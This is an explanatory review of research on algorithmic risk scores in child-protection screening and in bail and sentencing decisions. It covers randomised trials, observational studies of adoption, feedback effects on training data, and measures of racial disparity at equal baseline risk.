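The gain from extra investigations is limited partly because 59% of control children had no hospital visits, and an investigation can't lower a count of zero. Apart from this limit, the method assumes that an investigation would help every child by the same amount. If the score picked out the families that investigations help most, it could do better than these estimates suggest.

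A county could also keep its teams but require them to investigate above a certain score, much as Allegheny County did. To see whether this would help, Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out. In the control group, these children's later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, it was about 0.1 above average (p = 0.07 for the difference).

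A mandatory rule might therefore have protected some children whose teams had no score, but it would have helped less where teams could see one. Teams with the score did not investigate more of the highest-scoring children than teams without it, but they seem to have left fewer of the children in danger without an investigation. This finding is imprecise and concerns only one score. A high rate of later harm among children who were not investigated also does not prove that an investigation would have prevented it.

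### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County's tool began in 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result, which was that teams with the score investigated high-risk cases slightly more often and treated low-risk cases much as before.

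The trial could not settle whether the score helped children, because it randomised teams each day instead of households. A family reported more than once might get a team with the score one time and a team without it the next. If half the teams had the score, a family with three reports had a seven in eight chance that at least one report would go to a team with it. Over time, the two groups of children received increasingly similar treatment, which would hide a lasting benefit. The follow-up period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, when reports of maltreatment fell and teams began meeting online.

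The trial did produce unusually direct evidence of how workers use a score. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of team discussions about 207 referrals, some with the score and some without. Teams saw the score only after forming a view, so they moved on if it agreed with them. They found middling scores unhelpful, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by pointing out that it relied on old history.

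The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider because they could not rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into another report about the same child.

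The transcripts come from the first months of use, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts fit Grimon and Mills' finding that teams don't simply follow scores, but offer less support for the idea that a score improves the discussion. It may matter when teams see the score. In Grimon and Mills' county, teams opened it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could still influence which questions they asked.

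### Why the judge trials found something different

The score improved a measure of child welfare in Colorado, but in Dane County it had no detectable effect on arrests or missed court dates, and in Utah it mainly led judges to release more people. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since the confidence interval in Colorado reaches almost to zero and the Dane County interim analysis could have missed a modest benefit. The trials also differed in several ways that could explain the results.

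| | Judge trials | Colorado hotline trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A single judge | A team of about six, by consensus |
| What they see | Scores and a recommendation | A score without a recommendation |
| What the score uses | Nine facts about age and criminal history | Several hundred facts about the family |
| What the lottery assigned | Cases in Dane County, defendants in Utah | Households |
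| Main outcome | New arrests and missed court dates | Hospital visits |

The most important difference may be the effect of the intervention. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, as the Dane County researchers estimate, choosing more accurately who gets it can hardly reduce arrests. An investigation can lead to treatment, support or a child's removal from a dangerous home, so choosing the right families to investigate could matter more.

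The scores also saved different amounts of work. A judge can quickly take in nine facts from a criminal record, but a hotline team would need much longer to read a family's history. A recommendation may also focus attention on whether to agree with it, while a team given only a score has to work out what it means for the case.

Group discussion might also help, since one member can notice something the others missed. Grimon and Mills compared teams of different sizes to test this, but couldn't tell whether larger teams benefited more. Their trial also involved about 170 workers, so its result depends less on one person's habits than the Dane County result does, which mostly reflects a single court commissioner.

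The Dane County commissioner often mentioned the score in front of the defendant. Families in Colorado didn't see the score, so it could affect them only through the agency's decisions. As in Dane County, what workers learned from the scores could have influenced their decisions about the control group. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this. The benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of their sample.

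Results also differ within child protection. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score to help them decide which investigations needed closer scrutiny. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted on high scores, and more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Some of that fall could be a direct result of the foster placements, since neighbours and relatives are less likely to report concerns about a child who no longer lives at home.

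## What happened where the scores came into regular use

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found every state using some algorithm in its criminal justice system. Most courts and agencies that adopt a score start using it for every case at once, rather than for a randomly chosen group. To measure what the score changed, researchers therefore have to estimate what officials would have done without it.

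### Comparisons without a lottery

The simplest method compares decisions before and after a score arrives. It misleads if something else changes at the same time, such as the mix of cases. Suppose police arrest 100 people a week, 30 of them for minor offences. Judges release 27 of those 30 and 28 of the other 70, so the release rate is 55%. A new law then introduces a score and requires police to ticket 20 of the 30 minor offenders instead of arresting them. If judges decide as before, they now release 37 of 80 people, or 46%. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the score made judges stricter.

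In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared people booked just before and just after a risk assessment policy took effect overnight in Travis County, Texas. The narrow window left less time for anything else to change. They found that release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

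Researchers can also subtract the change in a group that the policy didn't affect from the change in the group that it did. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. When counties adopt a score at different times, those that haven't adopted it yet can serve as the comparison group.

When counties adopt a score at different times, estimates of its effect can be wrong if the comparison group includes earlier adopters. Suppose a score raises a county's release rate from 40% to 50% in the first year, and then judges go back to releasing 40%. County A adopts it in 2019 and County B in 2020. Between those years, B's rate rises by 10 points while A's falls by 10, so comparing them gives an effect of 20 points, twice the true first-year effect.

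A cut-off comparison is between people whose scores fall just below a line, such as the one between "moderate" and "high", and people whose scores fall just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the label or recommendation. But officials scored both groups, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened in a court with no score. It also gives little information about people far from the line.

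### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of booking and describes the case, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist that mostly covered criminal history. They told judges only the risk level, which was low for 0–5 points, moderate for 6–13 and high for 14 or more. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

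The economist Megan Stevenson first studied the combined effects of the law's provisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 points expected if judges had followed every recommendation.

Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation because Kentucky already had the score. One of the law's roughly 110 sections directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright dropped those offences, leaving about 131,000 cases. About 90% of them were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had decided against money bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

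In low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of decisions to set no money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where the rate barely changed. However, the checklist had changed in March 2011, which left less than three months of earlier data to show whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

This increase is larger than the 4-point rise in releases partly because the two studies measure different things. Some defendants pay money bail, so dropping the requirement doesn't change whether they are released. Albright also looks only at the first bail decision.

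The cut-offs give a second estimate. The table shows how much more often judges set no money bail for people just below each cut-off than for those just above it.

| Line between risk levels | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

After the law, the recommendation applied only to people below the line between moderate and high. People above that line also had a worse label and more felony convictions, but that was also true before the law. Subtracting the gap that existed before the law leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate among people with a score of 14.

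The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could reflect greater attention to the levels rather than the effect of the recommendation. The recommendation was the same for low and moderate risk, so comparing cases on either side of that line helps to separate the two effects. The gap there grew by only 2 points, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

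If the label caused the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, full attention would have widened it to 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. Greater attention can then explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points match Albright's conclusion that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% near the line. The 80% is uncertain because the 2-point growth it is based on is not statistically significant.

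Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share of decisions that set no money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge expects for a visible mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. On an invented scale, the judge expects 100 units of blame if the release goes wrong and considers jailing someone as bad as 30 units of blame. Release then carries an expected 20 units and money bail 15, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts the blame to 60 units, the expected total for release falls to 12 and the judge releases the defendant, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

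Evidence from elections fits this account. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

### Virginia's sentencing score

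In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing, where judges consider punishment as well as risk. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) tracked both the sentences and later reoffending.

Offenders who barely qualified for this recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it for fewer than half of the offenders who received it.

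Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect of adopting the score by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. Total incarceration and average sentence length for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges had shifted jail and prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring people. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges identify who was dangerous. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

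Part of the explanation is that judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, even though it is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of mercy for poor prediction, in bail as well as sentencing. The argument is weaker where the law requires bail judges to consider only flight risk. Even there, a judge reluctant to jail 20-year-olds would keep departing from a score such as the PSA, which adds points for being under 23.

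The researchers also tested whether prison made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Because a small difference in score changed the chance of incarceration, they could use the cut-off much as other studies use lenient and strict judges. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years, so the effect of prison doesn't explain the missing benefit.

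Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet incarceration rates and average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism for leniency. Albright proposes a similar explanation for Kentucky.

In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate a court that follows every recommendation and find less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that the simulation also produced slightly more reoffending. The increase would be larger if judges had incarcerated people who were more dangerous than their scores indicated.

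### How modest the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on scores in bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override recommendations and saw no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores.

Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite this analysis, call the reductions small. But if a court would otherwise incarcerate half of the people before it, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that share to about 39%. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

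The review also relies heavily on the Dane County trial, whose interim data could have missed a modest benefit. Seeing a score raised the release rate in the Utah trial from 18% to almost 24%, and Kentucky's recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%. The word "modest" therefore fits the measured effects on later crime better than the largest effects on decisions.

### The Allegheny evaluations

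Allegheny County hired Stanford researchers to evaluate the AFST. In *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), the county announced that the tool and "accompanying policy changes" had made screening decisions more accurate and reduced racial disparities. As in Kentucky, the result reflects the combined effect of the tool and the policy changes. The evaluation covers the tool's first version, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The county initially reported outcomes only for the first year, which is a serious limitation if the effects fade as they did in Texas.

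In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) used two measures of accuracy: the share of screened-in children for whom the county took further action after investigating, and the share of screened-out children with no re-referral within two months.

Either share can change without any improvement in how well workers rank cases. Suppose a county investigates 50 of 100 children and takes further action for 20 of those 50, or 40%. It then stops investigating the ten least worrying cases, one of which would have led to action. Now 19 of 40 investigations lead to action, or 47.5%. Accuracy has improved by this measure, but the county has missed a child it used to help. The evaluation also tracked workload, which helps reveal this kind of change.

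Neither measure covers every child, since one leaves out closed calls and the other investigated calls. Two months is also a short time for judging a tool that predicts placement over two years.

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), looked at a later version of the score. Its short-term goals included screening in more "higher risk" children. If the score itself defines higher risk, success would show that workers follow the score, not that the score is right. The longer-term goals included fewer removals. Removals are hard to interpret because a tool that works well could increase them at first by finding more children in danger.

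The county's rule for high scores would allow a comparison of children just below and just above the cut-off. In an invented example, workers investigate 60% of children who score 17 and 75% of those who score 18. Later, 10% of all children who score 17 go to hospital with an injury, compared with 8.5% of all who score 18. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the rule affects children only through investigation, 15 additional investigations per 100 children prevent 1.5 injuries, or one for every ten additional investigations. Children who score 17 and 18 differ in underlying risk, so a real study would use the exact probabilities behind the scores. It would still not show whether the county should investigate children who score 5.

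### Wrong scores and disputed inputs

Researchers can use a software error to measure how much a displayed score influences workers. For example, two similar families might both have a correct score of 10, while the screen shows 16 for one of them. If the error is unrelated to anything else workers know about the families, any consistent difference in how they treat such pairs comes from the displayed score.

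Allegheny County's software displayed wrong scores for a time. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on child welfare algorithms and reports that workers notice mistaken outputs and override them. Some workers instead change the information they enter to get a different score. Unlike an override, this alters the data and may mislead whoever builds the next model.

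Judges don't always catch such mistakes. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which miscalculated sentencing guidelines, some too high and some too low, changed the sentences judges gave.

Other critics object to the information used in the scores. Moon and colleagues cite audits, including one by researchers at the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, which found that child welfare models used legally protected characteristics and racially biased information. Evaluating accuracy can't settle this objection, because a score might help workers find children in danger and still penalise a family for facts that many people think the county should ignore.

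### When a score shapes the data for the next one

Once officials use a score, their decisions affect the records that developers will use to update it. In the earlier hotline example, an investigation cuts re-referrals from 60% to 10% for type A families but leaves type B at 20%. Suppose the county refits a model of recorded risk every year, then investigates 90% of the type the model flags and 10% of the other.

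| Year | Type investigated most | Recorded risk, type A | Recorded risk, type B | Type the next model flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15% | 20% | B |
| 2 | B | 55% | 20% | A |
| 3 | A | 15% | 20% | B |

The model's recommendation switches every year, although the families never change. Each time the county protects type A families, their recorded risk falls, and the next model's recommendation is to leave them alone. A model fitted only to screened-out families would estimate type A's risk at 60% every year.

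If judges jail everyone with the highest bail score, the court never learns how those people would have behaved if released, so new data will not correct the score if it is wrong about them. Errors in predicting foster-care placements can also go uncorrected if a hotline always closes low-scoring calls. If developers recorded the children in those calls as "not placed", the records would seem to confirm the low scores.

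When officials always follow the score, their decisions depend only on recorded facts, so unconfoundedness holds, but overlap disappears because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. Overrides restore some overlap, but officials often override a score because of something that isn't in the file, so decisions again depend on unrecorded information.

A high score that leads a judge to jail someone can also raise that person's score at the next arrest, even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Time in jail before trial raises the chance of conviction, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds a point to each of the three PSA totals.

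Agencies can limit these problems by recording the score officials saw and whether they followed it. They can also hide the score in a random share of cases, as the trials did. They can then see what officials decide without the score, and learn the outcomes for some people whom officials would have treated differently if they had seen it.

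## Racial disparities measured at equal underlying risk

Critics of risk scores often compare error rates across racial groups. If officials have intervened more often in one group, error rates calculated from recorded outcomes can make an unbiased score look biased. Researchers have therefore defined fairness in terms of Y(0), the outcome under the baseline decision, and have measured how differently judges, algorithms and child protection workers treat Black and white people with the same Y(0).

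### How recorded outcomes distort the comparison

Suppose a county's hotline receives calls about 100 Black families and 100 white families. In each group, 40 families would have another report if the county did not investigate, so baseline risk is equal. An investigation always prevents another report. The county investigates 75% of the Black families and 25% of the white families, regardless of their risk. A perfect predictor of Y(0) flags 40 families in each group.

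| | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had another report | 10 | 30 |
| Flagged, no other report because the county investigated | 30 | 10 |
| Not flagged, no other report | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 30 of 90 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The false positive rate is the share that the score flags among people who do not have the bad outcome. The score always predicts Y(0) correctly, so its false positive rate for that outcome is zero in both groups. When the rate is calculated from recorded outcomes instead, it is more than twice as high for Black families, and every apparent false positive is a family in which an investigation prevented the bad outcome.

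A county could equalise the recorded rates by removing flags from Black families at random, but it would have to remove about 23 of the 40. The score would then miss more than half of the Black families who would be reported again if they were not investigated, and none of the white ones.

Investigating both groups at the same rate doesn't prevent the distortion if investigations help one group more. Coston and colleagues describe a school that randomly assigns tutors to boys and girls, without knowing that tutoring helps only boys. A perfect prediction of who would fail without a tutor then has a higher recorded false positive rate for boys.

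Their Allegheny County data show a similar distortion. The baseline-risk model seemed poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to receive interventions that reduced their risk. The model was well calibrated for both races in the doubly robust test.

### When equality on recorded outcomes carries over

If R stands for race, the baseline risk of a racial group is

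P(Y(0)=1 | R) = P(Y=1 | R) + [P(Y(0)=1, D=1 | R) − P(Y(1)=1, D=1 | R)]

The bracketed term is the share of the group for whom intervention prevented a bad outcome, minus the share for whom it caused one. In the example, this gives 10% + 30% for Black families and 30% + 10% for white families, or 40% for both.

Coston and colleagues prove that equal recorded rates imply equal baseline risk only under a balance condition, which amounts to the bracket being the same for each race. They prove similar results for precision and error rates, under more complicated conditions. The theorems hold even if officials acted on unrecorded information.

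The condition for equal baseline risk would hold if race were unrelated to the decision among people with the same Y(0), and unrelated to the decision and Y(1) taken together. Coston and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing research suggesting that some races receive more intervention at the same level of risk. Even without such bias, intervention may work better for one group. The condition could still hold if these differences happened to cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that.

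They also tested the effect of applying a standard correction to the wrong outcomes, using their 100,000 simulated cases. The two groups in these cases had the same baseline risk, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received treatment. The correction adjusts scores until the average error is the same for both groups. For people with a bad outcome, the average error is one minus their average score.

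| Average error for people with a bad outcome | Group treated more | Group treated less |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcome, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Y(0), before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y(0), after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed a small gap in recorded errors but created a larger gap in errors about Y(0). It did most harm to the group that had received less treatment. In the hotline example above, equalising false positive rates would instead harm the group investigated more, so an analyst can't assume that the less-treated group will always be the one harmed. A second correction, which reweighted the data until both groups had the same recorded rate of bad outcomes, made their baseline rates unequal.

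Coston and colleagues didn't run these corrections on the Allegheny data, because the recorded rates there were already balanced by race. The test shows that a correction can backfire, but not how often this happens in real agencies.

### Equalising errors about Y(0)

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) develops a correction that uses Y(0) instead. Its criterion, counterfactual equalised odds, requires a score to flag people with the same Y(0) at the same rate in each group.

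They illustrate the need for it with a simulated school district. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of other students would fail. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the other students who do. In both groups, a new score flags 80% of students who failed and 10% of those who passed, so its recorded error rates are equal.

Of the minority students who need a tutor, 60% had one. If tutoring always works, they all passed, so the score flags only 10% of them. It flags 80% of the 40% who had no tutor. Overall, it flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 52% of the other students who need one. If the district gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who have a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

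The method starts with an existing yes-or-no flag and changes it at random for some people. An optimisation program chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag. The program minimises errors in predicting Y(0), weighted by how bad the agency considers each kind, while keeping the differences between the groups' error rates within chosen limits. The method uses doubly robust estimates in place of the missing outcomes, so it relies on unconfoundedness.

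Suppose the existing flag catches 80% of people with Y(0) = 1 in the first group and 60% in the second, with a false positive rate of 20% in both. If the program randomly keeps 73% of the flags in the first group and adds flags for 7% of its unflagged people, that group's rates also become 60% and 20%. Random changes add no information, so they can't make the flag more accurate for the second group. They equalize the rates by making the flag less accurate for the first group. An agency can avoid part of this loss by allowing a small difference in these rates between the groups.

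The finished rule needs only the existing flag and the person's group, so an agency could apply it to a commercial tool whose workings it can't see. Mishler and colleagues report that the rule performed well on simulated and real data. But an agency that refuses to use race in a score could not use the rule, and two people with identical files might receive different flags.

Equal error rates also conflict with equal precision when baseline risk differs. Suppose a score flags 75% of people with Y(0) = 1 and 20% of the rest, in both groups. If 40 of 100 people in one group have Y(0) = 1, the score flags 42 people, 30 of them (71%) correctly. If the other group has 20 such people per 100, the score flags 31, 15 of them (48%) correctly. Using Y(0) in place of recorded outcomes doesn't remove this conflict. Mishler and colleagues prefer equal error rates because, if officials rely mainly on the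 flag, people with the same Y(0) will face similar rates of intervention in both groups.

### Comparing a score with possible replacements

An agency could also replace its score with a fairer one. US employment law, for instance, can forbid a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Liu and colleagues, whose two-group theorem appeared in the discussion of bounds, study such choices using what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for one group, accuracy for the other group, or fairness without worsening at least one of the other two.

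Selective labels make the frontier hard to locate because the missing outcomes affect every algorithm's accuracy. Liu and colleagues solve part of this problem by filling in each missing outcome so that the existing algorithm's decision is correct. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, it must be better whatever the true outcomes are.

Suppose an alternative differs from the existing algorithm on ten people in each group. Eight of the ten have recorded outcomes, and the alternative is right about six and wrong about two. The other two outcomes are missing, so the test counts both against the alternative. It still makes at least two more correct decisions than the existing algorithm in each group.

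For this result, Liu and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' intervention rates. This measure can be computed without outcomes, which makes the problem easier, but it doesn't compare treatment at equal risk. If 40% of one group and 20% of another have Y(0) = 1, a perfect predictor would have a 20-percentage-point gap on this measure and no gap among people with the same Y(0). Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier for other measures of fairness if unconfoundedness and overlap hold.

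### Changing the decision or changing the person's race

"Counterfactual fairness" usually means that the decision would have been the same if the person had been of a different race. An analyst using Y(0) instead keeps the person's race the same and asks what would happen under a different decision.

Coston and colleagues argue that decisions about who needs help shouldn't rest on predictions of what would have happened if the person had been of another race. In their example, a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treated her as though she had been a boy all along, it might decide that she didn't need a tutor. A hotline worker likewise has to respond to the danger a child actually faces, even if discrimination contributed to it. Making such predictions also requires either building a full causal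 model of the person's life or leaving out important facts, such as criminal history, that race may have affected.

Another possible test is to show officials invented files that are identical except for race. Arnold and colleagues point out that this would miss disparities that arise through other facts in the file. If police discrimination gives Black defendants longer records, a judge who treats identical records the same way may still jail a higher share of Black than white defendants who would have come to court.

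Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, who also worked on the Dane County trial, proposed a criterion called principal fairness. It requires the decision to be independent of race among people with the same values of both Y(0) and Y(1). In that trial's terms, a judge should treat defendants of different races alike within each of the safe, preventable and risky groups.

Imai and Jiang's principal fairness criterion can give a different result from a test based on Y(0) alone. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in each of two groups would be arrested again if released, and cash bail would prevent 30 of those arrests in the first group and 10 in the second. A judge who sets cash bail only for the defendants whose arrests it would prevent satisfies principal fairness. But among defendants who would be arrested again if released, the judge sets bail for 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, which looks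 unfair based on Y(0) alone.

If the purpose of bail is to prevent misconduct, Imai and Jiang's criterion fits that purpose better, but it is much harder to check because it depends on both potential outcomes.

### Bail decisions in New York

Arnold and colleagues compared how often New York judges released white and Black defendants with the same Y(0). They used 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. They counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, and treated defendants whose cash bail was paid as released.

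The records show how many defendants of each race judges released and how many of those released committed misconduct, but not the average baseline risk for each race. No judge releases everyone. If one did, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants of each race would approximate that average, because cases are assigned to judges nearly at random.

For each racial group, Arnold and colleagues therefore plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate. They fit a line or curve through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the group's average risk. For example, if the misconduct rate is 30% for judges who release 80% of the group and 33% for judges who release 90%, a straight line gives an average risk of 36%.

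In the real data, fitting a straight line gives an average risk of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. Fitting a more flexible curve gives 34.6% and 43.6%, and the researchers prefer it because it leads to the smallest estimate of disparity. The table applies these figures to the overall release and misconduct rates.

| Out of 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
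| Would commit misconduct if released | 346 | 436 |
| Of these, judges released | 204 (59%) | 231 (53%) |
| Would not commit misconduct if released | 654 | 564 |
| Of these, judges released | 563 (86%) | 464 (82%) |

In both categories, judges released a smaller share of Black defendants than of white defendants. After adjusting for differences between courts and times, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants. Among defendants with the same Y(0), the gap was 4.2 points, so differences in risk account for about a third of the 6.8-point gap. The researchers estimate that 87% of judges favoured white defendants on this measure.

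Many studies adjust for recorded facts such as the charge and criminal record. When the researchers added controls for these two, the gap at equal Y(0) fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. Such controls can hide part of a disparity, because judges may treat the races differently by relying on those facts.

The method assumes that the pattern among existing judges continues up to a release rate of 100%, but it doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order. As a check, the researchers extrapolated each defendant's predicted misconduct, whose true average they could calculate. The result was close to the true average for both races, although the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed it.

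The disparity doesn't depend heavily on the extrapolation. With white risk at 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. Kolesár and colleagues calculated bounds for New York that put Black risk at no more than 43.5%. The estimated gap of 4.2 points is near the bottom of their range for the gap.

The researchers also fitted a model of how judges decide, which requires stronger assumptions. It suggests that judges both applied a stricter standard to Black defendants and relied on real differences in average risk between the races. Economists call the second practice statistical discrimination. Bail judges are not allowed to discriminate by race, even when race predicts misconduct.

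### Algorithms applied to the same defendants

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the same New York cases to test a machine-learning model that predicts misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. They set the model's cutoff so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. They also extrapolated across judges to estimate, for each race, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct and for whom the model recommends release.

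The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 points more often than for Black defendants. Between defendants with the same Y(0), the gap was 7.9 points, nearly twice the gap for judges. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

Most of the model's racial disparity is among defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The researchers' published figures imply that the model recommended release for about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the rates were about 85% and 83%, and the researchers could not distinguish this gap from zero.

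A gap like this can arise even if a score is accurate and the court treats everyone with the same estimated risk alike. Suppose 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would commit misconduct if released, whatever their race, and a court jails all high scorers and releases everyone else. One racial group of 100 defendants has 20 high scorers, and another group of 100 has 40. Of the defendants who would not commit misconduct, the court releases 64 of 72 (89%) in the first group and 48 of 64 (75%) in the second.

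This happens because Y(0) is what a person would actually do, which nobody knows at the hearing, while a score gives only a probability. If fairness means treating people with the same probability alike, this court is fair. Arnold and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition that includes disparities arising from accurate predictions. It follows the legal idea of disparate impact, which concerns the effects of a practice regardless of its intent.

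Selective labels made little difference here. When the researchers used only released defendants, the estimated gap was 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

### Child protection in Michigan

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to Michigan, where hotline calls go to whichever screener has waited longest. Local offices then assign most investigations by rotation. The researchers could therefore compare screeners with one another across 206,570 calls, and investigators with one another across 244,576 investigations.

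The baseline decision is to leave the child at home, with or without an investigation, and D=1 means placement in foster care. Y(0) is 1 if the agency would investigate the family again within six months. This outcome is missing only for the 2.0% of calls that led to placement. The researchers extrapolated to a placement rate of zero. Because so few outcomes were missing, even the worst-case bounds were narrow.

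White children had a slightly higher average risk than Black children, 14.1% compared with 12.9%. Yet the agency intervened more often for Black children than for white children with the same Y(0).

| Decision | Overall rate | Extra rate for Black children at equal Y(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Screener opens an investigation | 60% | 5.0 points |
| Investigator places an investigated child | 3.4% | 1.7 points |
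| Call ends in placement | 2.0% | 1.1 points |

Investigators accounted for most of the disparity in placement. In the raw data, screeners opened investigations for 63% of calls about Black children and 58% of calls about white children. Investigators then placed 4.2% of the investigated Black children and 3.0% of the investigated white children. If screeners had also opened investigations for 63% of calls about white children, the white placement rate would have risen from about 1.7% to 1.9%, still below the Black rate of 2.6%. Baron and colleagues make a similar calculation at equal Y(0) and attribute 13% to 19% of the disparity to screeners, depending on which stage they change first.

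Investigators can also affect later risk by referring a family to services. To account for this, the researchers compared children with the same risk after any such help, and the investigator gap was still 0.9 to 1.5 points.

*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) traces Black children's over-representation in most foster care systems to higher rates of investigation, and finds that investigators remove white and Black children at similar rates. These findings are compatible with the Michigan study, though they seem to contradict it. Over-representation relative to the whole population also reflects whom people report, whereas the Michigan study begins with calls already made. Removal rates can also be similar even when there is a disparity at equal risk, if the white children investigated are at greater risk, as they were in Michigan.

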